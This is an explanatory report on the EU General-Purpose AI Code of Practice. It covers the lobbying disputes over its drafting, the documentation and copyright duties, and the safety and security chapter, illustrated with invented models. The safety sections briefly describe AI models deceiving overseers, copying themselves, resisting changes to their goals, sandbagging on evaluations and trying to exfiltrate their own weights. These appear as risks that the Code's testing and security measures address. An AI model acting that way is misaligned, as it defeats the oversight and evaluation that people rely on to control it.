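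Corporate Europe Observatory presents these changes as a retreat from the second draft. On infringing output, the drafters largely returned to the first draft, which had also asked only for reasonable measures to reduce the risk. The third draft's provisions on datasets from other companies were weaker than those in either earlier draft.

Neither side was satisfied with the result. Torchio and Goodger criticise the final measures on lawful access and opt-outs for covering web crawling but not other ways of collecting data. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body for technology companies, thought the provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs had become worse for companies in the final version.

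### Complaints about access

The most detailed complaint about the process came from Corporate Europe Observatory on 30 April 2025. The organisation found that 15 US companies, nearly half of the total, were on the reported list of organisations invited to the provider workshops. Civil society groups, smaller businesses and most other participants could not attend. According to the Observatory's sources, these participants never received the minutes the Commission had promised them.

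At the general meetings, participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on them. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular questions, although some participants said it avoided controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves or write in a chat, only react with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop after the third draft. According to van der Geest, the organisers told them there that only minor changes were still possible.

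Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of participants but did not receive one. She wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies. Her organisation complained to Virkkunen about a "rushed procedure". Reporters Without Borders left the process. Other groups stayed because they feared the Code would become even weaker without them.

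The investigation also criticised the contractors that supported the AI Office. Two were consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, that had business ties to model providers, directly or through a parent company. The third was a think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies, whose corporate members included Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told Corporate Europe Observatory that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. The contractors mainly organised meetings and collected input, though sources said they also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters.

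Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying and relied partly on anonymous sources. The Commission's own documents confirm the group's central point, that providers had separate access to the chairs, but the accounts of missing minutes and avoided questions depend on what participants told the investigators. The Commission and the AI Office did not answer the group's questions before publication.

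The official justification was that providers would have to apply the Code. Farrell, who also took part in the debate as a policy expert at the think tank Pour Demain, called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society. Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers. That was true of the plenary, but the process had no votes, so numbers mattered less than the chance to speak to the people writing the text.

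Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that some observers praised the process as inclusive but thought its speed and technical difficulty made it hard to follow. Large companies could assign teams to the drafts, while civil society groups often had one or two people for the entire process.

The complaints grew in the final months. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* criticised bilateral meetings with leading US companies and their exclusive access to the latest text. In July, five MEPs, including Axel Voss and Brando Benifei, asked the Commission why most providers had reportedly received the full final draft when the Commission had not consulted Parliament on significant changes. *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Andrews, 2025) reports that the MEPs also objected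 to last-minute cuts to public transparency and weaker rules on risk assessment.

The drafts support at least part of the complaint about transparency. In November 2024 the chairs proposed that providers publish their safety frameworks and reports, with sensitive information redacted. The final Code requires them to publish only summaries. Torchio and Goodger think the Commission managed most of the drafting process skilfully, but experts in the working groups told them that the process became less open around the third draft.

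### Industry objections and US pressure

Technology companies argued that the drafters were adding duties that went beyond the Act. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobby paper, and Google and Microsoft made the same argument in their own papers. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, another lobby paper on that draft, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". It also described the working groups as led by members of civil society, although some organisations felt excluded from them.

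The objection that the drafters went beyond the Act had some basis. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models, but it does not explicitly require them to hire outsiders to do so. It also does not mention company boards, which the first draft would have made responsible for overseeing systemic risks. The drafters based both measures on the general duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks and on a recital that mentions accountability and governance processes. The Act tasked them with adding detail, and the dispute was about how much they could add before they created a new duty. The MEPs who complained in March thought the drafters had made the opposite mistake and left out duties that the Act contains.

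The chairs set out drafting principles in the first draft and kept them in the second. Measures had to be proportionate to the risk and necessary for their purpose, and smaller companies should have simpler ways to comply. In February 2025, after criticism from Meta and Google, Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden".

The political climate had changed since the EU passed the Act. In April 2025 the Commission published a plan to make Europe a leading AI continent, partly by reducing bureaucracy. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) saw this as a challenge for the Code, which had to put earlier rules into practice.

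The US government also intervened. Vice-President JD Vance warned at the Paris AI summit in February that EU regulation could "kill" the technology, and the Trump administration threatened tariffs in response to European fines and taxes on US technology companies. In April the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code (Euronews, 2025). According to Corporate Europe Observatory, citing Bloomberg, the Mission called the Code excessively burdensome and pushed for a pause in implementing the Act. Fortune (2025) reported that some lawmakers who had shaped the Act told the Commission they feared it would give in.

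Companies could also threaten not to sign. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would refuse unless the text changed significantly, and Google expressed doubts. A Code without the largest developers would have been little use to the AI Office. One civil society representative expected the drafters to give companies "enough to get them to sign". But companies that refused would still have to meet their duties under the Act.

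### The call for a delay

In late May 2025 the news service MLex reported that the Commission was considering a pause in the Act's implementation. The EU had recently set a precedent by postponing its rules on corporate sustainability reporting with a "stop-the-clock" directive. Torchio and Goodger write, however, that the Commission had considered a pause only if there were problems with technical standards.

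Companies that develop AI models and businesses that use them continued to press for a delay that summer. One practical reason was that on 10 July the Commission still had not published its guidelines on which companies count as providers of general-purpose models. Boniface de Champris of CCIA said companies were "left in the dark" and needed a fair period to comply.

The Commission refused to postpone the duties, which it could not enforce until August 2026 anyway. Benifei told Andrews that providers had obtained "important concessions" during the drafting and now had no excuse not to uphold the Code.

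## What the Code asks of every provider

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two give every provider of a general-purpose model a way to show that it meets its duties under Article 53, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Providers can sign individual chapters, and xAI signed only the one on safety and security. Article 53 also requires a public summary of training content, which has a template outside the Code.

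### The Model Documentation Form

Oliver and Bommasani (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, put the information that a provider has to document into a single form. Signatories must have all of it ready when they place a model on the market, but they may record it in another format. The fields fall into eight groups:

- general information, such as the model's name, release dates and any earlier model it builds on
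- model properties, such as architecture, size, and types of input and output
- methods of distribution and licences
- intended uses and the technical requirements for building on the model
- the training process and the reasons for key design choices
- the data used for training, testing and validation
- computing resources used for training
- energy consumption

Crosses beside each field in the Code's Model Documentation Form show whether the information is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. Signatories should give these companies the information marked for them without waiting for a request. The AI Office must request its information, state the legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what it strictly needs. National authorities send their requests through the AI Office, for example when checking a high-risk system that one company has built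 on another's model. All recipients must protect trade secrets.

Suppose a company releases Heron, an invented model with 62 billion parameters that customers can run on their own servers under a commercial licence. Some of its entries might look like this:

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on Heron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Transformer that takes text and images and produces text | Same | Same |
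| Number of parameters | 6.2 × 10^10 | 50–100 billion | 50–100 billion |
| Sources of data | Web crawling, public datasets, synthetic data | Same | Same |
| Amount of training data | 9.4 × 10^12 tokens | 9 × 10^12 tokens | Not included |
| Training compute | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | Not included |
| Training time | 50 days, or 100,000 days of work for one Nvidia H100 chip | 1–3 months | Not included |
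| Energy used for training | 2,900 MWh | 2,900 MWh | Not included |
| Required hardware | Not included | Not included | Two GPUs with 80 GB of memory each |

The AI Office gets the most precise figures. It could see that Heron's training used about a third of the compute at which regulators presume systemic risk, while a national authority would see only the order of magnitude.

Other fields call for short descriptions. The European Commission's fillable version, the *Model Documentation Form*, recommends 20 words on the architecture and 400 on the training process. Its sample answer on training describes a model that first learns to predict the next word and then learns from human preferences. That lets a regulator understand the method without giving a competitor nearly enough detail to copy the model.

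The form mostly requires providers to describe what they did. For instance, one field covers methods used to address biases in the training data, "if any", so a provider that used none could say so and still complete it. The form has no field for evaluation results, although Article 53 mentions them. The AI Office can request additional information, and the Safety and Security chapter requires more documentation for models with systemic risk.

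Signatories must update the documentation when the model changes and keep earlier versions until 10 years after the model's release on the EU market. When the AI Office requests information, it sets the deadline. Companies building on the model may ask for further information if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act. The signatory has 14 days to provide it, barring exceptional circumstances, and may still protect its trade secrets.

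The public has no right to see the form, though the chapter encourages signatories to consider publishing some or all of it. The Act's exemption for free and open-source models also applies to this chapter. A company that becomes a provider by modifying someone else's model has to document only the modification.

Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, considers the transparency requirements easy to meet, partly because advanced models can now fill in the forms. It calls copyright "a thornier issue".

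### The five copyright measures

The five measures in the Copyright chapter describe the copyright policy that Article 53 requires. The European Commission's published chapter states that following the Code "does not constitute compliance" with copyright law itself. A signatory could therefore carry out all five measures and still lose an infringement case.

Signatories also have to check their policy against national law before copying works in a member state. The law firm Latham & Watkins points out in *EU AI Act* that the EU has no single copyright law, because each of the 27 member states has put the EU's copyright directives into its own law.

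Measure 1.1 requires signatories to set out a policy in a single document, assign responsibility within the company for carrying it out, and keep it up to date. The Code only encourages them to publish a summary.

Measure 1.2 applies when signatories crawl the web or have someone do it for them. They must not bypass paywalls or other effective technical barriers, and they must exclude websites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area have recognised as persistent copyright infringers on a commercial scale. Neither commitment is limited to reasonable efforts, but the second does not cover piracy sites that no court or authority has yet recognised. The first draft asked only for reasonable measures against piracy sites, but it did not limit them to recognised sites.

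Under Measure 1.3, signatories must use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt. They must also publish information about their crawlers and how they handle opt-outs, and offer automatic notifications when that information changes. COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) claims that the final Code dropped all commitments to public disclosure, but this measure contradicts that.

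The commitment covers crawling, not datasets that a signatory obtains from another company. Earlier drafts required some checks on such datasets. The drafters deleted this requirement after criticism from all sides, according to COMMUNIA. Copyright law still applies to these datasets, but a signatory can comply with Measure 1.3 even if it buys one without checking how the seller handled opt-outs.

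Under Measure 1.4, signatories must take "appropriate and proportionate" technical measures to prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. Signatories can meet this requirement even if some infringing outputs occur, and the effort expected can depend on the size of the company. The third draft had focused on "memorisation", a model's retention of passages from its training data, but the drafters dropped the term because it has no legal definition.

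Signatories must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms of use, a requirement that is easy to check. An open-source provider cannot impose such a ban through its licence, so it only has to warn users in the documentation.

Measure 1.5 requires signatories to give rightsholders a contact point and a way to submit electronic complaints about breaches of the Code's copyright commitments. Signatories must handle these complaints diligently and "within a reasonable time", but may ignore any that are clearly unfounded or that repeat one they have already answered. The measure sets no fixed deadline like the 14 days for answering information requests from companies building on a model, and it does not specify what a signatory must do if a complaint is justified.

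### Which opt-outs count

The second commitment in Measure 1.3 is the most open-ended part of the chapter. Besides robots.txt, signatories must follow other machine-readable opt-outs if an international or European standards body has adopted them. They must also follow opt-outs that are technically workable, widely used by rightsholders and "generally agreed" in discussions at EU level. The final text is stricter here than earlier drafts, which asked only for best efforts on opt-outs other than robots.txt.

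Rightsholders wanted this commitment because robots.txt applies to locations on a website, and only the site's operator can edit it. A musician, for example, cannot change a streaming service's robots.txt file. An opt-out in a music file's metadata would travel with the recording. But websites routinely strip metadata and anyone can alter it, as Boniface de Champris of the trade body CCIA points out in *Copyright & AI* (2026).

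Between 1 December 2025 and 23 January 2026, the Commission consulted on possible opt-outs, according to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*. The law firm CMS explains that workshops were then supposed to produce an agreed list. Participants disagreed at the first one, in June 2026, and the Commission postponed the second. De Champris considers none of the seven options fit for purpose and complains that the Commission excluded technology trade associations from the workshops.

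The Commission has also been studying a central registry of opt-outs, according to its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). The registry would use digital fingerprints to recognise a work from its content, which could help where both robots.txt and metadata fail.

In late October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced plans to support a common opt-out from AI training. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, says Anthropic's Kevin Kelley wrote the proposal. Publishers that want to refuse training by several companies currently need a separate robots.txt rule for each. Media News' *Google poprze wspólny znacznik robots.txt do blokowania trenowania AI* explains that publishers could instead use one entry for every company that supports the scheme. A publisher could, for example, refuse training on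 its whole site except a folder of press material. A general rule blocking all crawlers would not count as a refusal of training, and companies could give priority to instructions that name them.

InfoCom's *Εκπαίδευση AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun to apply the new opt-out, OpenAI expects to start within months, Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027 and Google plans to start during 2027. Microsoft and Google warned that publishers who opt out may appear less often in AI services. The Code encourages signatories with search engines to prevent opt-outs from harming a site's search indexing, but this provision does not cover AI-generated answers.

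Kelley's proposal is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that maintains the robots.txt standard. As Measure 1.3 is worded, signatories would have to follow the proposal only if a standards body adopted it or it was included on the EU's agreed list.

### Too weak for rightsholders, too strict for developers

Rightsholders refused to support the third draft, saying in STM's *Joint statement on the third draft of the EU AI Act’s GPAI* that it "contravenes EU law". On 30 July 2025, 40 organisations representing groups such as writers, musicians, film producers and news publishers also rejected the final Code, calling it a "missed opportunity" in IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025). They argue that legislators wrote the copyright duties in Article 53 to help rightsholders "exercise and enforce their rights", but that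 the Code does not give them the means to do so.

The text supports much of this criticism. Measure 1.5 requires complaints to be "adequately substantiated", but rightsholders cannot see the documentation form, and they can see a summary of the copyright policy only if the signatory chooses to publish one. They may be able to show that a crawler visited their site, but not what the company did with the material.

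A case before the EU's Court of Justice illustrates the problem. The Hungarian publisher Like Company accuses Google of using its articles to train Gemini and to answer users' questions. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the court not to answer the questions about training, partly because there was no evidence that Google had used the articles for training, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*. The European Publishers Council replied in *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism’s Expense* (2026) that a lack of evidence does not prove that a company never used a work.

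Szpunar thinks the exception for text and data mining covers training in principle, as long as the company had lawful access and the rightsholder had not appropriately opted out (Hannes Snellman, *AI And Copyright*, 2026). The European Publishers Council reads his reasoning as supporting opt-outs in ordinary language, such as a sentence in a website's terms of use. If the court agreed that such opt-outs count, a provider could follow every machine-readable signal the Code requires and still infringe copyright. His opinion does not bind the court, which will rule in the coming months (Landauro and Foo, *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*, 2026).

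Developers object that the chapter goes beyond the law. CCIA criticised its provisions on complaints and opt-outs, as well as the final Code's "specific requirements for search engines". The objection on complaints has merit, because Article 53 requires a copyright policy and respect for opt-outs but does not mention a complaints system. The objection on search engines is weaker, because the Code only encourages action.

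The Act requires providers to identify opt-outs using "state-of-the-art technologies", which gives the drafters a reason to look beyond robots.txt. But signatories have to accept future protocols without knowing what they will cost or how well they will work. De Champris adds that EU copyright law deliberately leaves the technical format open and that the Commission, which is not a standards body, should not choose one. If no standards body has adopted an opt-out protocol, the Code requires general agreement on it, so a list imposed by the Commission alone would not meet the Code's terms.

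Developers got their way on one disputed point, whether the copyright chapter should cover training outside the EU. Recital 106 of the Act states that a provider's copyright policy should apply wherever the provider trains its models, so a company training in the United States would have to respect European opt-outs. The first two drafts of the Code referred to this recital, but the final chapter does not. Latham & Watkins thinks the drafters left it out deliberately and that this gives providers some flexibility. The recital is still part of the Act, although it is not binding.

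Some of what rightsholders want would require new legislation. In autumn 2026 the Commission consulted on possible copyright reforms, including independent audits and a duty to disclose evidence in court. Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026) also lists a presumption that a provider has used a work, which the provider could rebut. The presumption would address the lack of evidence in cases such as Like Company's, but the Commission has not committed to any of these options.

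## What the Code asks of providers of the most advanced models

The Safety and Security chapter is the longest of the Code's three chapters and applies only to models with systemic risk. Its ten commitments describe how signatories can meet their duties under Article 55.

Nine of the 13 chairs and vice-chairs wrote the Safety and Security chapter. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they drafted the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers. They warn that the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP could cover hundreds of models within a few years, and ask the Commission to update the threshold or find other ways to limit the duties to the most capable models.

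Signatories write one Safety and Security Framework for all their models. They then identify each model's risks, analyse them and decide whether the risks are acceptable. If not, they add safeguards and repeat the process. They must complete the full process before releasing the model, and run lighter tests, such as automated ones, throughout its development and use.

### The Safety and Security Framework

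The first commitment that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is to adopt a "state-of-the-art" Framework. It has to cover:

- the points at which the company will run its lighter tests, for example after a certain amount of training
- how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable
- the safeguards it would need at each level of risk
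- when it expects its models to reach the next level
- who is responsible for managing risks
- whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to develop or release models

The signatory must approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before releasing that model. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

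Signatories must review the Framework at least every 12 months, or earlier if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate, for instance after a serious incident. They must also check whether they followed it and record any departures. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments had already promised to publish safety frameworks, but not to give a regulator an unredacted version or a list of the times they broke their own rules.

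The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which "goes beyond best practice". Signatories will often have to work at that level, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. The standard therefore rises as methods improve, without amendments to the Code.

### The four risks that every signatory must assess

Under the second commitment, signatories identify the systemic risks of each model. They must always include four:

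- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** the model makes it much easier to develop, obtain or use such weapons, or makes an attack or accident much more harmful.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. The model might, for example, deceive its overseers, copy itself or resist changes to its goals.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding software vulnerabilities and writing the code to exploit them.
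- **Harmful manipulation:** the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter's examples include risks to privacy, the environment, democratic processes and non-discrimination. Discrimination was on the mandatory list in the first draft. A signatory has to treat such a risk as systemic only if the risk meets the Act's definition.

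For each risk it identifies, the signatory then writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. In a cyber offence scenario, for example, a criminal group might use the model to find a flaw in software used by many hospitals, then attack the hospitals all at once. The signatory decides how many scenarios it needs and how detailed they should be.

### Testing the model

Under the third commitment, signatories analyse each risk. They gather background information, for example from incident databases and expert interviews, and test the model. They then work out how the risk could lead to harm, and estimate how likely and how severe that harm would be.

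The tests can include red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously, and human uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model. Signatories must also test without a fixed script, because a standard set of questions might miss unexpected behaviour.

A weak test could make a dangerous model look safe. Signatories must therefore try to bring out the model's full abilities at least as well as people who might misuse it could. If criminals could connect the model to hacking tools, the testers should do so too. Signatories must also minimise the risk of "sandbagging", in which a model recognises a test and deliberately performs badly.

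Testing teams need enough time, computing power and access, including to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and test methods. A signatory may express its final estimate of a risk as a word such as "moderate", without calculating a probability or an amount of damage.

Signatories continue to analyse the model after release. They can collect reports from users, search public forums for signs of misuse, or pay people who find flaws. If they offer their own products based on the model, they must also monitor it in those products.

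### When outsiders must test the model

In addition to their own tests, signatories must have qualified, independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk before release. The chapter allows two exceptions. The first applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for that risk. The second applies if the signatory cannot find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. The signatory can then release the model without an external test, but must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

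The second exception addresses the concern in the first draft that there might be too few competent evaluators. But a company that would prefer not to find one could exploit the exception by offering unattractive terms to discourage applicants. Signatories must justify using either exception to the AI Office.

Evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory. The text does not specify when fees from a signatory make an evaluator financially dependent on it, which could matter in a small market with few clients.

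After release, signatories also have to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to three things, unless the first exception applies:

- the most capable version of the model on the market
- the reasoning steps that this version writes before it answers, if available
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards

The signatory publishes its criteria for selecting evaluators. If evaluators follow certain rules, such as not misusing personal data, the signatory may not retaliate against them for their tests or findings. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These provisions are among the firmest in the chapter, although the signatory still decides how many evaluators are adequate.

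### Models no riskier than an earlier one

Under the "similarly safe or safer" rule, signatories need not repeat work on models that add little risk. An earlier model can serve as the reference if it completed the full assessment and the AI Office received its Model Report. Models released before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025 can also serve as references, even without such an assessment. In both cases, the signatory must have detailed knowledge of the reference model and no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

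The new model must then meet three conditions. The signatory must not foresee a materially different risk scenario, the new model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, and no known difference between the models may materially increase the risk. The signatory may disregard small gains in capability if they do not materially increase the risk.

The comparison applies to one risk at a time, so a new model could avoid external testing for biological risks but still need it for cyber offence. If the model passes for every risk the signatory has identified, the signatory also does not have to update its Model Report every six months.

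The rule suits a cheaper or smaller version of an existing model. However, each new model can become the reference for the next once it has completed the assessment, so small gains over several releases could add up to a model that is clearly more capable than the first. The text does not explicitly limit such a series, but the signatory still has to assess each model and find its risks acceptable.

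If a reference model loses its status, for example because researchers discover a danger in it, the signatory has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. The newer model can stay on the market in the meantime, unless there are other grounds for withdrawing it.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Under the fourth commitment, which is central to the chapter, signatories define risk tiers, which are levels of risk based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. Signatories must use tiers for the four risks above, but they can use different criteria for other risks if tiers do not suit them.

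A model can reach a tier and still be acceptable. The signatory describes in its Framework which safeguards each tier requires and explains why the risk would be acceptable with them. It then adds a safety margin to account for weak tests, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that might fail.

Suppose a company sets a cyber tier at solving 50% of a set of difficult hacking tasks, with a margin of ten percentage points. A model that solves 43% would count as reaching the tier, and the company would need the corresponding safeguards before releasing it. Another company could set the tier at 70%, with a margin of five points, and release an equally capable model without those safeguards. The chapter does not rule out either choice if the company can justify it.

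Signatories define their risk criteria in advance, but they may update their Framework whenever they consider it appropriate. Nothing explicitly prohibits them from raising a tier shortly before a model would reach it. They would have to explain the change in a log and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days, so the regulator would at least see it. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, sees setting criteria in advance as the main protection, but it overstates the effect when it argues that companies therefore cannot flexibly adjust their tolerance for risk before a release.

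If a risk is unacceptable, the signatory may not proceed with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. This includes internal use, so a company cannot avoid the rule by keeping the model for its own researchers. If the model is already on the market, the signatory may have to restrict or withdraw it.

### Safety and security measures

Under the fifth commitment, signatories must put in place appropriate safety measures that can withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. The chapter lists several optional measures, including removing harmful material from the training data, filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and giving vetted users access first. The right choice depends partly on how the company releases the model, since anyone who downloads the weights can remove a filter that works well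 in an online service.

The sixth commitment protects the model itself. Signatories set a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers their defences should withstand. These must include insiders and what the chapter calls "non-state external threats". The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's copy describes the external attackers as roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. They start with major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target.

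The Code counts AI models as insiders, along with employees, because a model might try to copy its own weights out of the company's systems. Signatories must therefore isolate models in restricted computing environments, among other measures.

The minimum does not mention foreign governments, but the Security Goal must also include "other expected threat actors", so a company that expects a state to try to steal its model should plan for that. But the company decides whether to expect such an attempt, and defending against a state could cost far more than defending against a criminal group.

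An appendix lists the security measures in more detail:

- multi-factor authentication and regular software updates
- a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights
- encryption with at least 256-bit security
- background checks on people who could gain access to the weights
- a review at least every six months of who and what has access
- simulated attacks and rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses

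Signatories may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. They may also introduce the measures in stages as a model becomes more capable.

The commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from it. The commitment also ends once the signatory publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

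### The Model Report

The seventh commitment requires a Safety and Security Model Report for each model, although one report can cover several closely related models. The report's most important part is a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The signatory must also describe the conditions under which this justification would no longer hold.

The rest of the report lets the AI Office check that reasoning. It contains all test results relevant to understanding the risks, at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any available reports from external evaluators. The signatory also compares the model's risks with and without safeguards, describes how it intends the model to behave, and outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

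The AI Office does not approve the report before release. It must receive the report by the time the model goes on the market, so a signatory could send it on launch day. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can delay the full report by up to 15 business days, provided it immediately sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. The AI Office might therefore have little or no time to object before people start using the model.

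Signatories must update the report when something undermines their justification, such as a serious incident or a material change in the model's capabilities. If they make the change themselves, they must finish the update before offering the changed model. For their most capable models, they must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model is unchanged, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or the "similarly safe or safer" rule applies.

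### Responsibility within the company

The eighth commitment requires signatories to assign responsibility within the company for overseeing risks, managing them, monitoring that work, and checking that it is adequate. The chapter describes one arrangement that is presumed to be sufficient. A board committee oversees risk management, executives such as the head of research manage the risks of their own activities, and another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors that work. Internal audit gives the board assurance that the process works.

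The executive who monitors risks must not also be responsible for research or product development. Otherwise, the same person might have to choose between launching a product on time and reporting a problem with it. Smaller companies can use a simpler structure, but all signatories must provide enough staff, money, information and computing power.

Signatories must also promote a "healthy risk culture". The chapter's examples include anonymous surveys in which staff feel comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against employees who report risks to the authorities. It presents the absence of retaliation only as a possible sign of a healthy culture, although CSET reads it as a commitment that signatories are expected to make. Signatories do explicitly promise not to retaliate against external evaluators. Employees may have separate protection under EU whistleblower law, but the chairs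 and vice-chairs think that law has gaps and asked the AI Office to set up its own reporting channel.

### Reporting serious incidents

The ninth commitment gives deadlines for an initial report to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities. They depend on the harm:

| Harm | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
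| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. Signatories must also report if they suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that the model led to the harm, even indirectly. Exceptional circumstances can justify a later report.

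The initial report covers what happened, who suffered harm, how the model was involved and what the signatory is doing about it. The signatory does not need to have established the root cause yet, and it notes any other information that is missing. It sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Reporting an incident does not count as admitting wrongdoing.

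On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a form for serious incident reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from the law firm act legal, suggests that such a form would have a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. It also explains that companies have to collect information before anything goes wrong, because evidence of how an incident developed is often scattered, and the company may have lost or overwritten it by the time it learns of the harm.

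### Records and publication

Under the tenth commitment, signatories keep detailed records of the model, its tests and its safeguards for at least 10 years after release. They also record their key decisions and their reasons for relying on particular methods. The AI Office can ask for any of this information. Signatories keep records of serious incidents for at least five years.

The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and may remove sensitive commercial information. They do not have to publish anything about models that qualify as similarly safe or safer. CSET criticises this because it limits how far outsiders can examine companies' practices. A company could argue that publishing a summary would not reduce any risk, and only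 the AI Office would have the full documents needed to judge that claim.

### An example from notification to incident

Suppose the company behind Heron, the invented model from the previous chapter of the Code, has signed the Code and plans a successor called Osprey. It intends to train Osprey with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the threshold. Osprey would be the company's first model with systemic risk.

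Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will meet it. The company therefore cannot wait until it has finished training. It could contest the classification in the same notification, but suppose it accepts it and uses nearly all the time it has:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The company approves the training plan and knows that Osprey will exceed the threshold. |
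| 15 March | It notifies the Commission, on the last possible day. |
| 12 April | It approves its Framework, four weeks after the notification. |
| 19 April | It sends the Framework to the AI Office, five business days later. |
| 1 September | It releases Osprey and sends the Model Report. |
| 10 November | It learns that criminals used Osprey to break into an insurer's network and steal customer data. |
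| 15 November | It sends the initial incident report, within five days. |
| 13 December | It sends an update, four weeks after the initial report. |
| 20 December | It resolves the incident by introducing new safeguards. |
| 18 February 2028 | It sends the final incident report, 60 days later. |
| 1 March 2028 | It sends an updated Model Report, six months after the release, if the incident has not already led to one. |

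The company has to approve its Framework in April, long before it knows what Osprey can do. It must also plan external tests well ahead of the release. If it keeps a public call for evaluators open for 20 business days and then allows 20 more for testing, it has to open the call by 7 July, or earlier to leave time for choosing the evaluators. If the AI Office accepted a delay, the company could submit the full Model Report as late as 22 September.

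The incident deadline would have been 12 November if the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted a power grid. The company would also have to examine whether the attack undermines its reasons for considering Osprey's cyber risk acceptable. If it does, the company would have to repeat the full assessment and update the Model Report within a reasonable time, and might have to restrict Osprey until it has better safeguards.

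### What the text fixes and what companies decide

All the dates in this example follow from the text. Whether Osprey was safe enough to release on 1 September depends on criteria that the company wrote itself. The same division runs through most of the chapter:

| Subject | Fixed in the text | Decided by the signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Tiers must be measurable, and the model must not have reached at least one | Where each tier begins and how much risk is acceptable |
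| Safety margin | It must reflect uncertainty about the model, tests and safeguards | Its size |
| External evaluators | They must be qualified and independent, and signatories can normally delay their findings by no more than 30 business days | Which evaluators to choose and how many |
| Security | Attackers comparable to ten professionals with up to €1 million, and at least 256-bit encryption | Which other attackers to expect |
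| Model Report | At least five samples per relevant test, and an update every six months for the most capable models | Which tests to run and how to express the risk |
| Incidents | Initial report within 2 to 15 days | Whether the model's involvement is reasonably likely |

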